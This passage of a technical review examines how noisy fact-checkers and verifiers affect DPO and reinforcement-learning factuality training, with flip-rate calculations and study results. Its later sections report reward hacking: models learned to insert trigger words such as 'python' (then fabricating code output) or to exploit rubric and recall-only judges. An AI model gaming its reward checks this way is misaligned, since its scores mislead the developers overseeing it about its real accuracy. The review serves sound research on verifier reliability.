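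The margin contributed more than the reversal did. Reversal alone lowered the average rate from 20.0% to 16.3%, and adding the margin lowered it further to 7.9%. This may be partly because F-DPO concentrates training on the pairs that differ in truth, while standard DPO puts more than half of its initial weight on factual ties.

The 10,000 false/false ties made little difference to F-DPO. When the researchers dropped them, the hallucination rate rose on three models and fell on two, while the average factuality score rose on four of the five.

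### Results outside the training data

On the held-out Skywork prompts, the seven models' average hallucination rate was 22.0% before training, 22.1% after DPO and 11.6% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the averages were 3.5%, 4.5% and 3.1%. F-DPO still did better than DPO on these prompts, but it lost most of its advantage over the untrained models, which had less room for improvement, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Yuan, Chen and colleagues also found in *Beyond Under-Alignment* that models tuned for factual accuracy gain little or nothing outside the domain of their training data.

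Putting accuracy ahead of the original preferences did not make answers noticeably less helpful. On AlpacaEval, the average helpfulness score was 8.19 out of 10 after F-DPO and 8.11 after DPO. Qwen3-8B was again the main exception; its score dropped from 8.21 to 8.00.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Its questions are about common misconceptions and come with lists of true and false answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct option first, and MC2 measures how much probability it gives to all the true options. BLEU-4 measures how closely the model's written answers match the wording of the reference answers. All scores are in percent.

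| Training | MC1 | MC2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 50.0 | 35.7 | 10.6 |
| DPO | 47.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| F-DPO | 58.5 | 53.1 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 39.3 | 29.6 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers, then DPO | 45.2 | 34.0 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers, then F-DPO | 56.1 | 51.5 | 10.2 |

F-DPO's 8.5-point gain on MC1 is hard to explain by chance and suggests the model learned more than how to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini favors. The evidence that standard DPO made the model worse is weaker, because its MC1 score fell by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions, and its MC2 score rose slightly.

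The paper also lists a third multiple-choice score, MC3, which equals MC1 in every row even though the two should measure different things. The scoring may therefore differ from the official version, so comparing these figures with those in other papers would be unwise.

The improvement was also limited to choosing among given options. F-DPO's written answers were no closer to the reference answers than before as measured by BLEU-4, although this measure is crude because a true answer can use different words. Fine-tuning on true answers raised BLEU-4 but lowered both multiple-choice scores.

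Chaduvula and colleagues did not run standard DPO with reversed labels on TruthfulQA, so the gain could come from the repaired labels, the added margin or both. The only evidence for the effect of reversal alone is still GPT-4o-mini's scores.

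## Pairs ranked by automatic fact checking

Chaduvula and colleagues marked each answer as a whole true or false. Other researchers using DPO to improve factuality check each claim separately, so they can also rank answers that are all partly wrong. Verifiers misjudge some claims, which can flip a pair's label. If the errors are independent, the flip rate is simple to calculate.

### How developers make factual pairs

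The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, usually the one in training, writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Another model splits each answer into claims, short statements that contain one fact each.
3. A verifier looks up evidence for each claim, in Wikipedia or through a web search, and decides whether the evidence supports it.
4. The answer with the higher factual precision (the share of its claims that the verifier finds supported) becomes the chosen answer.

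Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model checked them against the relevant Wikipedia article, a procedure called FActScore. Tian and colleagues trained on every pair of answers to the same prompt unless their scores tied exactly, giving up to 13,320 pairs of biographies.

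On Llama 2 7B, the share of correct claims rose from 70.1% to 89.5% in biographies and from 63.5% to 78.3% in medical answers. Because FActScore produced both the labels and these results, the researchers also paid people to check answers from Llama 1 7B. For biographies, people measured a gain of 26 points and FActScore measured 25. For medical answers, people measured a gain of 18 points, about a third less than the 27 points measured by FActScore.

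Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used a more recent method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 4,000 synthetic prompts that call for factual answers. For each prompt, they sampled ten answers and scored them with VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims and searches the web for evidence. They took the pair with the widest gap in factual precision if the gap exceeded 0.1 and the chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected answer's. This left 3,700 pairs.

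The length limit is needed because the more accurate answer is often the shorter one, and DPO can learn to be brief instead of accurate. The limit also helps because an answer with five claims is much more likely than one with 20 to get a perfect score by luck. Without it, the widest score gap would often involve a very short answer.

Factual precision, averaged over six benchmarks, was 45.0% for the original model, 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 67.8% after DPO. The number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 25.7. But GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's on only 37.8% of prompts.

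One probable reason is that factual precision does not measure relevance, so a label can be right about accuracy and still favor the less useful answer. In an early experiment with reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded precision alone, the win rate was 43.5%. Adding a reward for relevance and general quality raised it to 54.4%, while precision fell only from 69.7% to 68.1%.

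Most of these methods use the model's own answers, because training on more accurate answers from outside the model can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written using retrieved documents over its own, and its FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5. When Gu and colleagues took the chosen answers from a model that could read a reference document, training lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 39.4%.

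### How claim errors flip a pair

Suppose each answer has 20 claims, and the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, with independent errors. An answer with a true precision of 0.80 has 16 true claims and 4 false ones. On average the verifier accepts

0.9 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 15.2 claims

with a variance of

16 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.08

The verifier accepts an average of 13.8 claims from an answer with a true precision of 0.70, with a variance of 2.22. The better answer therefore leads by 1.4 claims on average, and the standard deviation of that lead is √(2.08 + 2.22), or 2.07. Under a normal approximation, the verifier misorders the pair with probability Φ(−1.4/2.07), about 25%.

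If the worse answer has a true precision of 0.50 instead, the average lead is 4.2 claims, with a standard deviation of 2.14, and the flip probability is about 2.5%. Independent claim errors therefore mainly flip the labels of close pairs, much like the Gaussian noise in the T5 experiments.

However, a verifier that accepts one false claim in five would be unusually good. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verifiers accept claims annotated as unsupported. It used FaStFact-Bench, which has 6,954 human-labelled claims, and 22,532 claims from the data behind VeriFastScore, a faster alternative to VeriScore.

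| Verifier | Web or document search | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench | Same, VeriFastScore data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Yes | 47% | 57% |
| SAFE | Yes | 66% | 64% |
| VeriScore | Yes | 50% | 55% |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36% | 38% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | Yes | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 42% | 69% |

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many supported claims the verifiers wrongly reject, but the accuracy scores they report allow an estimate. If about 30% of the claims in the VeriFastScore data are unsupported, as in the EAVer training set, VeriScore wrongly rejects about 19% of the supported claims and EAVer about 13%.

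The next table repeats the calculation with less accurate verifiers. The last row is close to the estimate for VeriScore.

| True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Flip rate, 0.80 against 0.70 | Flip rate, 0.80 against 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 36% | 16% |
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 26% |

Longer answers lower the flip rate because errors average out over more claims. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, VeriScore found about 46 claims per answer from the untrained model. With that many claims, the flip rates in the last row would be 37% and 16%.

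Lin and colleagues tested their own verifier more directly by ranking answers by the number of false claims it detected and comparing this ranking with one based on human annotation. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.34. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so without ties the verifier would have reversed about 33% of the pairs. This figure may not apply exactly to DPO, because the comparison mixed answers to different prompts and counted errors instead of measuring precision.

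Labels from this verifier still improved factual accuracy. On Llama 2 70B, adding pairs ranked by the verifier to ordinary preference pairs raised the FActScore of biographies from 42.3 to 44.9 and lowered false claims per biography from 35.0 to 30.3.

### What a minimum gap buys and costs

A developer can discard pairs whose measured gap is small, even without knowing the true gap between the two answers. The table shows the effect of doing this with the verifier that accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, again with 20 claims per answer. In half of the pairs, the answers have true precisions of 0.80 and 0.70 (close), and in the other half, 0.80 and 0.50 (wide).

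The last column shows the number of pairs remaining from every 100, multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is their overall flip rate. Under the inverse-square rule for data, this is the number of correctly labelled pairs that would be equally useful.

| Minimum measured gap | Close pairs kept | Flip rate, close pairs | Wide pairs kept | Flip rate, all kept pairs | Worth in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
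| None, ties dropped | 85% | 21% | 97% | 11% | 56 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 14% | 90% | 6% | 57 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 6% | 63% | 1% | 38 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 2% | 27% | 0.1% | 15 |

(The flip rate for close pairs starts at 21% instead of 25% because the earlier figure counts half of the ties as flips.)

A minimum gap of 0.1 roughly halves the flip rate but discards a fifth of the pairs, and the two effects cancel. Stricter limits produce cleaner labels but discard too much data, including most of the wide pairs at 0.3. This calculation counts every correctly ordered pair equally, so it understates the benefit of a stricter limit if the model learns more from wide pairs. Discarding pairs also matters less for developers who can easily sample more answers.

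The right minimum gap depends on the verifier, because verifier errors shrink the measured gaps. On average, the measured gap equals the true gap times the difference between the rates at which the verifier accepts true and false claims. If those rates are 90% and 20%, a true gap of 0.30 is measured as 0.21. If they are 80% and 50%, it is measured as 0.09, so a minimum of 0.1 would remove many of the pairs that a developer most wants to keep.

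The only available comparison of rules for selecting pairs found almost no difference between them. Lin and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and built two datasets. The first paired only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, which gave 3,315 pairs. The second used every pair whose scores differed by at least 0.2, which gave 5,126. After DPO, the FActScore was 44.9 with the first dataset and 45.0 with the second.

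### Why the widest gap attracts verifier errors

A minimum gap of 0.1 is nearly meaningless when the pair is chosen for having the widest of many measured gaps. Suppose all ten answers to a prompt have exactly 15 true claims and 5 false ones. If the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the answers' measured precisions vary with a standard deviation of 0.073. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed values are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the widest measured gap would average 0.23 even though the answers are equally accurate. With 45 claims per answer, it would still average 0.15.

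Such a pair is a tie with a random label. Chen and colleagues kept about 3,700 of 4,000 prompts, so their limits on gap and length rarely excluded a prompt altogether. The number of pairs that were close to ties is unknown.

The rule works much better when the answers do differ. If true precision varies among the ten answers with a standard deviation of 0.10, the flip probability is about 26% for a randomly chosen pair but only about 3% for the pair with the widest measured gap. That gap would average 0.31, and verifier errors would still account for about half of it. Often the verifier has missed false claims in the chosen answer and failed to confirm true ones in the rejected answer, so the chosen answer contains more errors than its score suggests.

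These estimates assume independent errors, but recurring errors are harder to handle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise in reinforcement learning, describes a noise correction that failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

### Keeping only pairs on which two metrics agree

A developer can also check each pair with a second metric. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, May 2026) trained models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). The model wrote two similarly worded summaries of each text, and the researchers scored both with two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore measures how similar a summary's meaning is to the source's, and SummaC estimates whether the source logically implies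 the summary.

Ye and colleagues kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

The benefit of filtering can be roughly estimated from the rate of disagreement. If the metrics made independent errors at the same rate, an average disagreement of 31% would mean that each was wrong on about 19% of pairs. Both would be wrong on 4% of pairs, so about 5% of the labels left after filtering would be flipped. By the inverse-square rule, the filtered dataset would be worth about 45% more than the full dataset labelled by one metric, despite having 31% fewer pairs. If the metrics tend to make the same errors, the true flip rate is higher than 5% and can't be estimated from the rate of disagreement.

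They tested the filter on four models, from the 406-million-parameter BART to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using two methods of generating pairs. They scored the trained models' summaries with a third metric, AlignScore. The table averages the results over the models and generation methods.

| Labels used for DPO | AlignScore, XSUM | AlignScore, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 72.6 | 88.8 |
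| SBERTScore only | 75.9 | 91.5 |
| SummaC only | 78.1 | 90.7 |
| Both, without filter | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Both, with filter | 82.7 | 92.9 |

Filtering raised the score by 2.7 points on XSUM but only 0.3 on TL;DR. It helped in 11 of the 16 comparisons and hurt in the other five. Four of those five were on TL;DR with the two older models, BART and GPT-J. The largest gain was with BART on XSUM, from 78.5 to 86.6.

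Without the filter, pairs on which the metrics disagree apparently enter training with both labels, since Ye and colleagues mention contradictory labels appearing in different batches. Such pairs act as ties rather than flips. If 31% of pairs are ties, about 69% of the signal would remain, which is consistent with the modest average gain from removing them.

The scores and the labels may miss the same errors, because AlignScore and SummaC both test whether the source implies the summary. The trained models also reduced their risk of error by leaving out details. When GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, it preferred the summaries from before DPO in seven of eight comparisons.

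### Similar pairs need accurate labels

Ye and colleagues also varied how similar the two summaries were. For BART on XSUM, the first summary always came from beam search, which tracks several likely word sequences and returns the most probable one. The second was the runner-up from the same search, a summary from greedy decoding (which picks the most likely next word at each step), or one produced by random sampling.

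They compared their metric-based labels with an earlier method that always labels the beam-search summary as chosen. Before DPO, BART's AlignScore was 61.9.

| Second summary | Similarity to the first | AlignScore, beam search always chosen | AlignScore, metrics choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam-search runner-up | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sampling | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

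The least similar pairs worked best with the fixed rule, but the similar pairs worked far better with labels from the metrics. The summaries' average scores help explain why. Randomly sampled summaries had an average AlignScore of 19.2, compared with 61.9 for the best beam-search summary, so a rule that always prefers the latter is nearly always right about those pairs. The second-best beam-search summary averaged 61.5, so the same rule is little better than chance when the two beam-search summaries are paired.

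The drop to 36.3 with greedy decoding is worse than one would expect from random labels. Greedy summaries were only slightly less accurate on average (58.9), so many labels must have been wrong. The wrong labels also always favored beam search over greedy decoding, so DPO may have learned the difference between the two methods instead of accuracy.

Two similar summaries may differ only in a name or a number. If the label is right, DPO can then train the model mainly on that fact, whereas a pair with different wording also teaches it about style and length. Similarly worded summaries are often close in quality, but a wrong name or number can make the gap large. Making the summaries even more similar does not always help. Across the four models and two datasets, the runner-up pairs beat the greedy pairs in four of the eight comparisons and lost in the other four.

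### Correct labels on partly wrong answers

Even with a correct label, DPO on whole answers rewards some false claims and penalizes some true ones. If the chosen answer has 16 true claims out of 20 and the rejected one has 10 out of 20, training pushes 4 false claims up and 10 true claims down, so 14 of the 40 claims (35%) are pushed in the wrong direction.

For answers with equal numbers of claims, the share of claims pushed the wrong way is (1 − gap)/2, where the gap is the difference in true precision between the answers. This share is 45% for a gap of 0.10 and 35% for a gap of 0.30. If each claim is treated as having its own label, the share is a flip rate e, and the remaining signal, 1 − 2e, equals the gap. This favors wide gaps even when the verifier makes no errors.

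Mask-DPO addresses the problem by leaving some sentences out of the loss. Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each of about 8,000 questions and used the verifier ANAH-v2 to mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The loss included only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. The other sentences stayed in the model's context, but training did not push their probabilities up or down.

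They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without this mask and tested both versions on 177 questions about new topics. The scores are the share of sentences (ANAH-v2) or claims (FActScore) judged correct.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on whole answers | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, which may explain why its scores rise so much more than the other evaluator's. But under both evaluators, the gain from masking is about half the gain from ordinary DPO.

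Mask-DPO raised the FActScore on biographies, a task outside the training data, from 30.3% to 39.4%. The model wrote fewer true claims per biography (12.2 instead of 16.8) and far fewer false ones (15.2 instead of 31.6), so part of the improvement came from making fewer claims overall.

Masking should tolerate a poor verifier fairly well, even though it relies on verdicts about individual sentences, while ranking averages over many. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and the same two answers contain 16 and 10 true claims, training would push up about 16.4 claims in the chosen answer, 2 of them false. It would push down 6 claims in the rejected answer, one of them true. About 13% of the unmasked claims would be pushed in the wrong direction, compared with 35% of all claims without the mask. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, the share would be 7%.

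### The missing test of verifier error

No published study appears to have varied a verifier's error rate while holding the answers fixed, then trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The flip rates derived above are therefore predictions about labels, and nobody has measured how they affect a trained model's accuracy.

Several experiments come close by changing part of the verifier. Tian and colleagues also scored claims without looking anything up. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it repeatedly and measured how often the answers agreed. Using GPT-3.5 to decide which answers matched gave worse results than comparing words. With the confidence measure they used for their main results, the share of correct claims in biographies was 79.4% with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with word matching. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5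 errs in both. This explanation is plausible for a ranking because an error that shifts both scores equally leaves their order unchanged.

Lin and colleagues tried to improve their verifier by skipping sentences that contain no facts, such as "Of course." The classifier that picked out these sentences was unreliable, and the FActScore after DPO fell from 45.0 to 42.9, losing most of the gain from adding factual pairs.

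Gu and colleagues compared two verifiers but did not hold everything else constant. With ANAH-v2 as the judge, ordinary DPO on pairs labelled by ANAH-v2 scored 68.4%, while the method of Tian and colleagues, which uses FActScore for its labels, scored 56.8%. With FActScore as the judge, the scores were only 23.4% and 22.7%, so the judge matters at least as much here as the labels.

The most encouraging result for weak verifiers comes from *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarize hospital stays. An 8-billion-parameter verifier compared each claim with the patient's records. Even its most confident warnings of a contradiction were right only 29% of the time, and they caught 18% of the contradicted claims.

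Liu and colleagues therefore relied on large differences between whole summaries. From eight candidates per prompt, they selected pairs whose overall scores differed widely, with at least one confident warning in the rejected summary and at most one in the chosen one. The number of claims in the two summaries could differ by no more than six, so that the model would not learn to avoid errors by saying less. These rules left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. On average, the verifier found 0.5 contradicted claims in the chosen summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones.

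After DPO, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the same verifier, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. In 100 blind comparisons, two researchers found the trained model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original model's 18 times. So a verifier that is usually wrong when it flags a claim can still produce useful pairs. But the study used only one verifier, so it can't show how much better the results would have been with a more accurate one.

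An experiment that varied verifier error would also need a reliable way to score the results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) retrained five factuality methods, including FLAME. They reproduced FLAME's gain in accuracy in its original setting, but its win rate on general instructions was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on four shared datasets. With two exceptions on long answers, none did significantly better than the starting model. Switching the judge or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did, and excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that produce long answers. The study used small LoRA adapters and a starting model that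 already had extensive preference training, so other models may improve more. But because the automatic scores are so unstable, only human fact-checking could reliably show how much harm an extra ten points of verifier error does.

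## Verifiers that repeat the same mistake

The flip rates calculated for factual pairs assume that errors on different claims are independent, but real fact checkers often repeat the same error. A checker that lacks sources on an obscure topic will fail on that topic every time, and averaging over more claims won't help. Controlled evidence on repeated errors comes mostly from reinforcement learning, where a model trains directly on a verifier's scores.

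### How fact checkers fail in patterns

*FIRE* (2024) presents a fact-checking system and includes a manual review of the system's failures on three datasets. The main problem was too little evidence, especially for long claims with many parts. The system also made errors by matching too strictly. For example, it rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the game appeared in the evidence as "Word-Cross Puzzle".

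*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces evidence through a checker. When the evidence was easy to find, the checker had all of it in 56 of its 62 wrong verdicts. In a harder setting, the evidence was missing from the collection in 37 errors, present but not retrieved in 28, and fully retrieved in 20.

Missing sources can flip labels in a consistent direction. Suppose one answer about a little-known composer makes 15 true claims, but the checker can't find sources for five. Another answer makes ten claims on well-documented points, and the checker catches the only false one. The true precisions are 100% and 90%, but the measured ones are 67% and 90%, so the less accurate answer is labeled as chosen. Doubling the length of both answers would not change these figures, and similar pairs would all favor the answer with fewer obscure details.

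False acceptances also follow patterns. In a human review of *VeriFastScore* (2025), 76% of the verification errors were false acceptances, often because the evidence partly matched the claim or concerned a similar person or place. The system also missed some claims in about 29% of the reviewed cases. In half of those, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so false statements near the beginning would not have lowered the answer's score.

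Errors can also cluster on hard questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* reports that GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution.

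Suppose the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong answers at every difficulty. A developer pairs correct answers with wrong ones and keeps the pairs in which the verifier accepted exactly one answer. About 29% of the labels in the hardest quarter would then be flipped, compared with 0.3% in the easiest.

### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier scores each one as right or wrong. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their question, and the updated model then writes the next batch. If the model produces a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, training makes such answers more common. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback loop, because the answers and labels are complete before training starts.

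In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these sums exactly, the researchers could add chosen errors to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
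|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
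| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3-7B ended well below the result it reached without verifier errors when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false rejections were also fairly harmless, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. For example, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English.

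Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. A verifier that accepted nearly right answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the answers to a question then usually got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound arithmetic, whereas with "python" it wrote code and made up the output.

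The researchers repeated the test with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases caused collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and a plateau if they tended to appear in correct ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually faded before the model could exploit them. The trigger also had to work reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the model no longer exploited the error.

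### Why one-sided errors did worse

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above the true answer or only those below it. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but final accuracy was lower than with the original two-sided range, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

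A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the model's answers scatter evenly around some target value. If the verifier accepts any answer within 10% of the truth, the best target is still the truth, though the model gets no extra reward for being more precise than that. If the verifier accepts only answers from 0 to 10% too high, it rewards the model most for aiming 5% too high, because a model aiming at the truth would fall below it, and be rejected, half the time.

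A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the result of training.

### Errors the model cannot trigger

*Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30%.

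For random errors, the strength of the learning signal is one minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. If both rates equal e, this is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for random flips in DPO. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO training usually has both, so the drop in performance from random flips in DPO doesn't contradict these results.

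Some systematic errors are specific to particular questions, so the model can't exploit them on others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies naturally occurring errors of this kind in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, which an incorrect program can pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or a larger set of about 105 per task, with five 400-step runs for each set.

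The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test set, but the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances changed little, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models.

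The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the tests were rewarding existing mistakes. Many of these programs looked like honest attempts, and no single trick worked across tasks. (Some weren't even wrong. Zhang's audit confirmed real bugs in 48% of the falsely accepted programs, while most of the others had failed the larger test set for reasons such as faulty tests.)

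The difference between this result and the collapse with "python" probably depends on whether one behavior exploits the verifier on many questions. A fact checker could make both kinds of error. Confusing two people with the same name affects only a few prompts, but rewarding answers that leave out obscure details could affect thousands.

Training can also exploit errors in general-purpose judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers with the majority vote of a reference panel. One was GPT-4o-mini, which Chaduvula and colleagues used to label their factual pairs and score the results. It agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time. When a model was trained on its scores, those scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The other verifier agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to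 the panel's during training.

A verifier that checks only part of an answer can cause a similar split. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against an exact verifier raised the true score of a model's explanations from 0.73 to 0.87. When the verifier measured only recall, its score reached 0.97, but the true score ended at 0.69. The model had learned to cite more items per explanation.

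The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What carries over to fixed pairs

A model trained once with DPO on fixed pairs can't learn to exploit new verifier errors, because no verifier scores its outputs during training. Training would favor the word "Certainly", for example, only if it already appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

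A model trained with DPO can still learn a pattern that is already in the labels. In DPO simulations, patterned flips moved the learned preference away from the true one. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3 wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraphs after DPO on pairs labelled by a biased reward model.

One-sided errors by a fact checker would also do more harm in DPO than balanced ones, though this is an inference. If the checker is equally lenient toward both answers in a pair, their order doesn't change. But if it consistently marks down obscure details, DPO can learn to leave them out.

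Building a fixed dataset can select for verifier errors, just as choosing pairs with the widest measured gap can. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that the risk grows with the number of answers sampled per prompt. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong and the verifier accepts each with probability 5%, independently. The chance that it accepts at least one is 5% with one answer, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. If the accepted answers share a feature, DPO can learn it in a single round.

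### What happens when developers refresh the labels

In iterative DPO, the developer trains the model, samples new answers from it, labels them and trains again. This should restore the feedback loop that fixed pairs lack, because if the first round makes an error more common, there are more examples of it to label as chosen in the second.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this with formatting. They gave a reward model a bias toward bold text and lists by adding a small number of biased pairs to its training data. They then used it to label answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one version of the Llama model once on answers to 60,000 prompts, and another in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new answers from the updated model each time. Both used the same number of reward-model queries.

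| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

After its first round, the iterative model was about as biased as the model trained once on three times as many prompts, so most of the additional bias came from the later rounds. Repeated labelling also raised the win rate, but some of that gain may not be real improvement, because the GPT-4 judge is itself biased toward bold text and lists.

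The new answers may be only part of the explanation, because the researchers also replaced the reference model after each round. If each round reached its optimum, it would apply the factor e^(r/β) from DPO's derivation again, so three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β a third as large. This would amplify a bias even if the new answers revealed no new errors.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also points to accumulated movement as a cause. Repeated DPO strengthened a trait from cycle to cycle when training continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The experiment trained each model to resemble its predecessor, so it doesn't show whether restarting would also stop a biased verifier from selecting the same errors again.

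Repeated rounds don't always cause a rapid decline. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems fell from 35.9% to 34.1% over four rounds of DPO on unreliable, systematically wrong feedback.

A verifier may also become less reliable as the model it checks improves. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared different models instead of following one through training, so they did not directly test whether a verifier would catch a smaller share of errors across rounds of DPO.

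None of these iterative DPO experiments used a fact checker, so the effect of using one over repeated rounds is also an inference. A developer could look for the checker's mistakes by having people or a stricter checker review a sample of the chosen answers after each round. Zhang's results suggest that such a review is useful even before training. Comparing the two test sets on 16 sampled programs per task largely predicted which tasks would have false acceptances. False acceptances made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the tasks this comparison flagged and 2.1% on the others.

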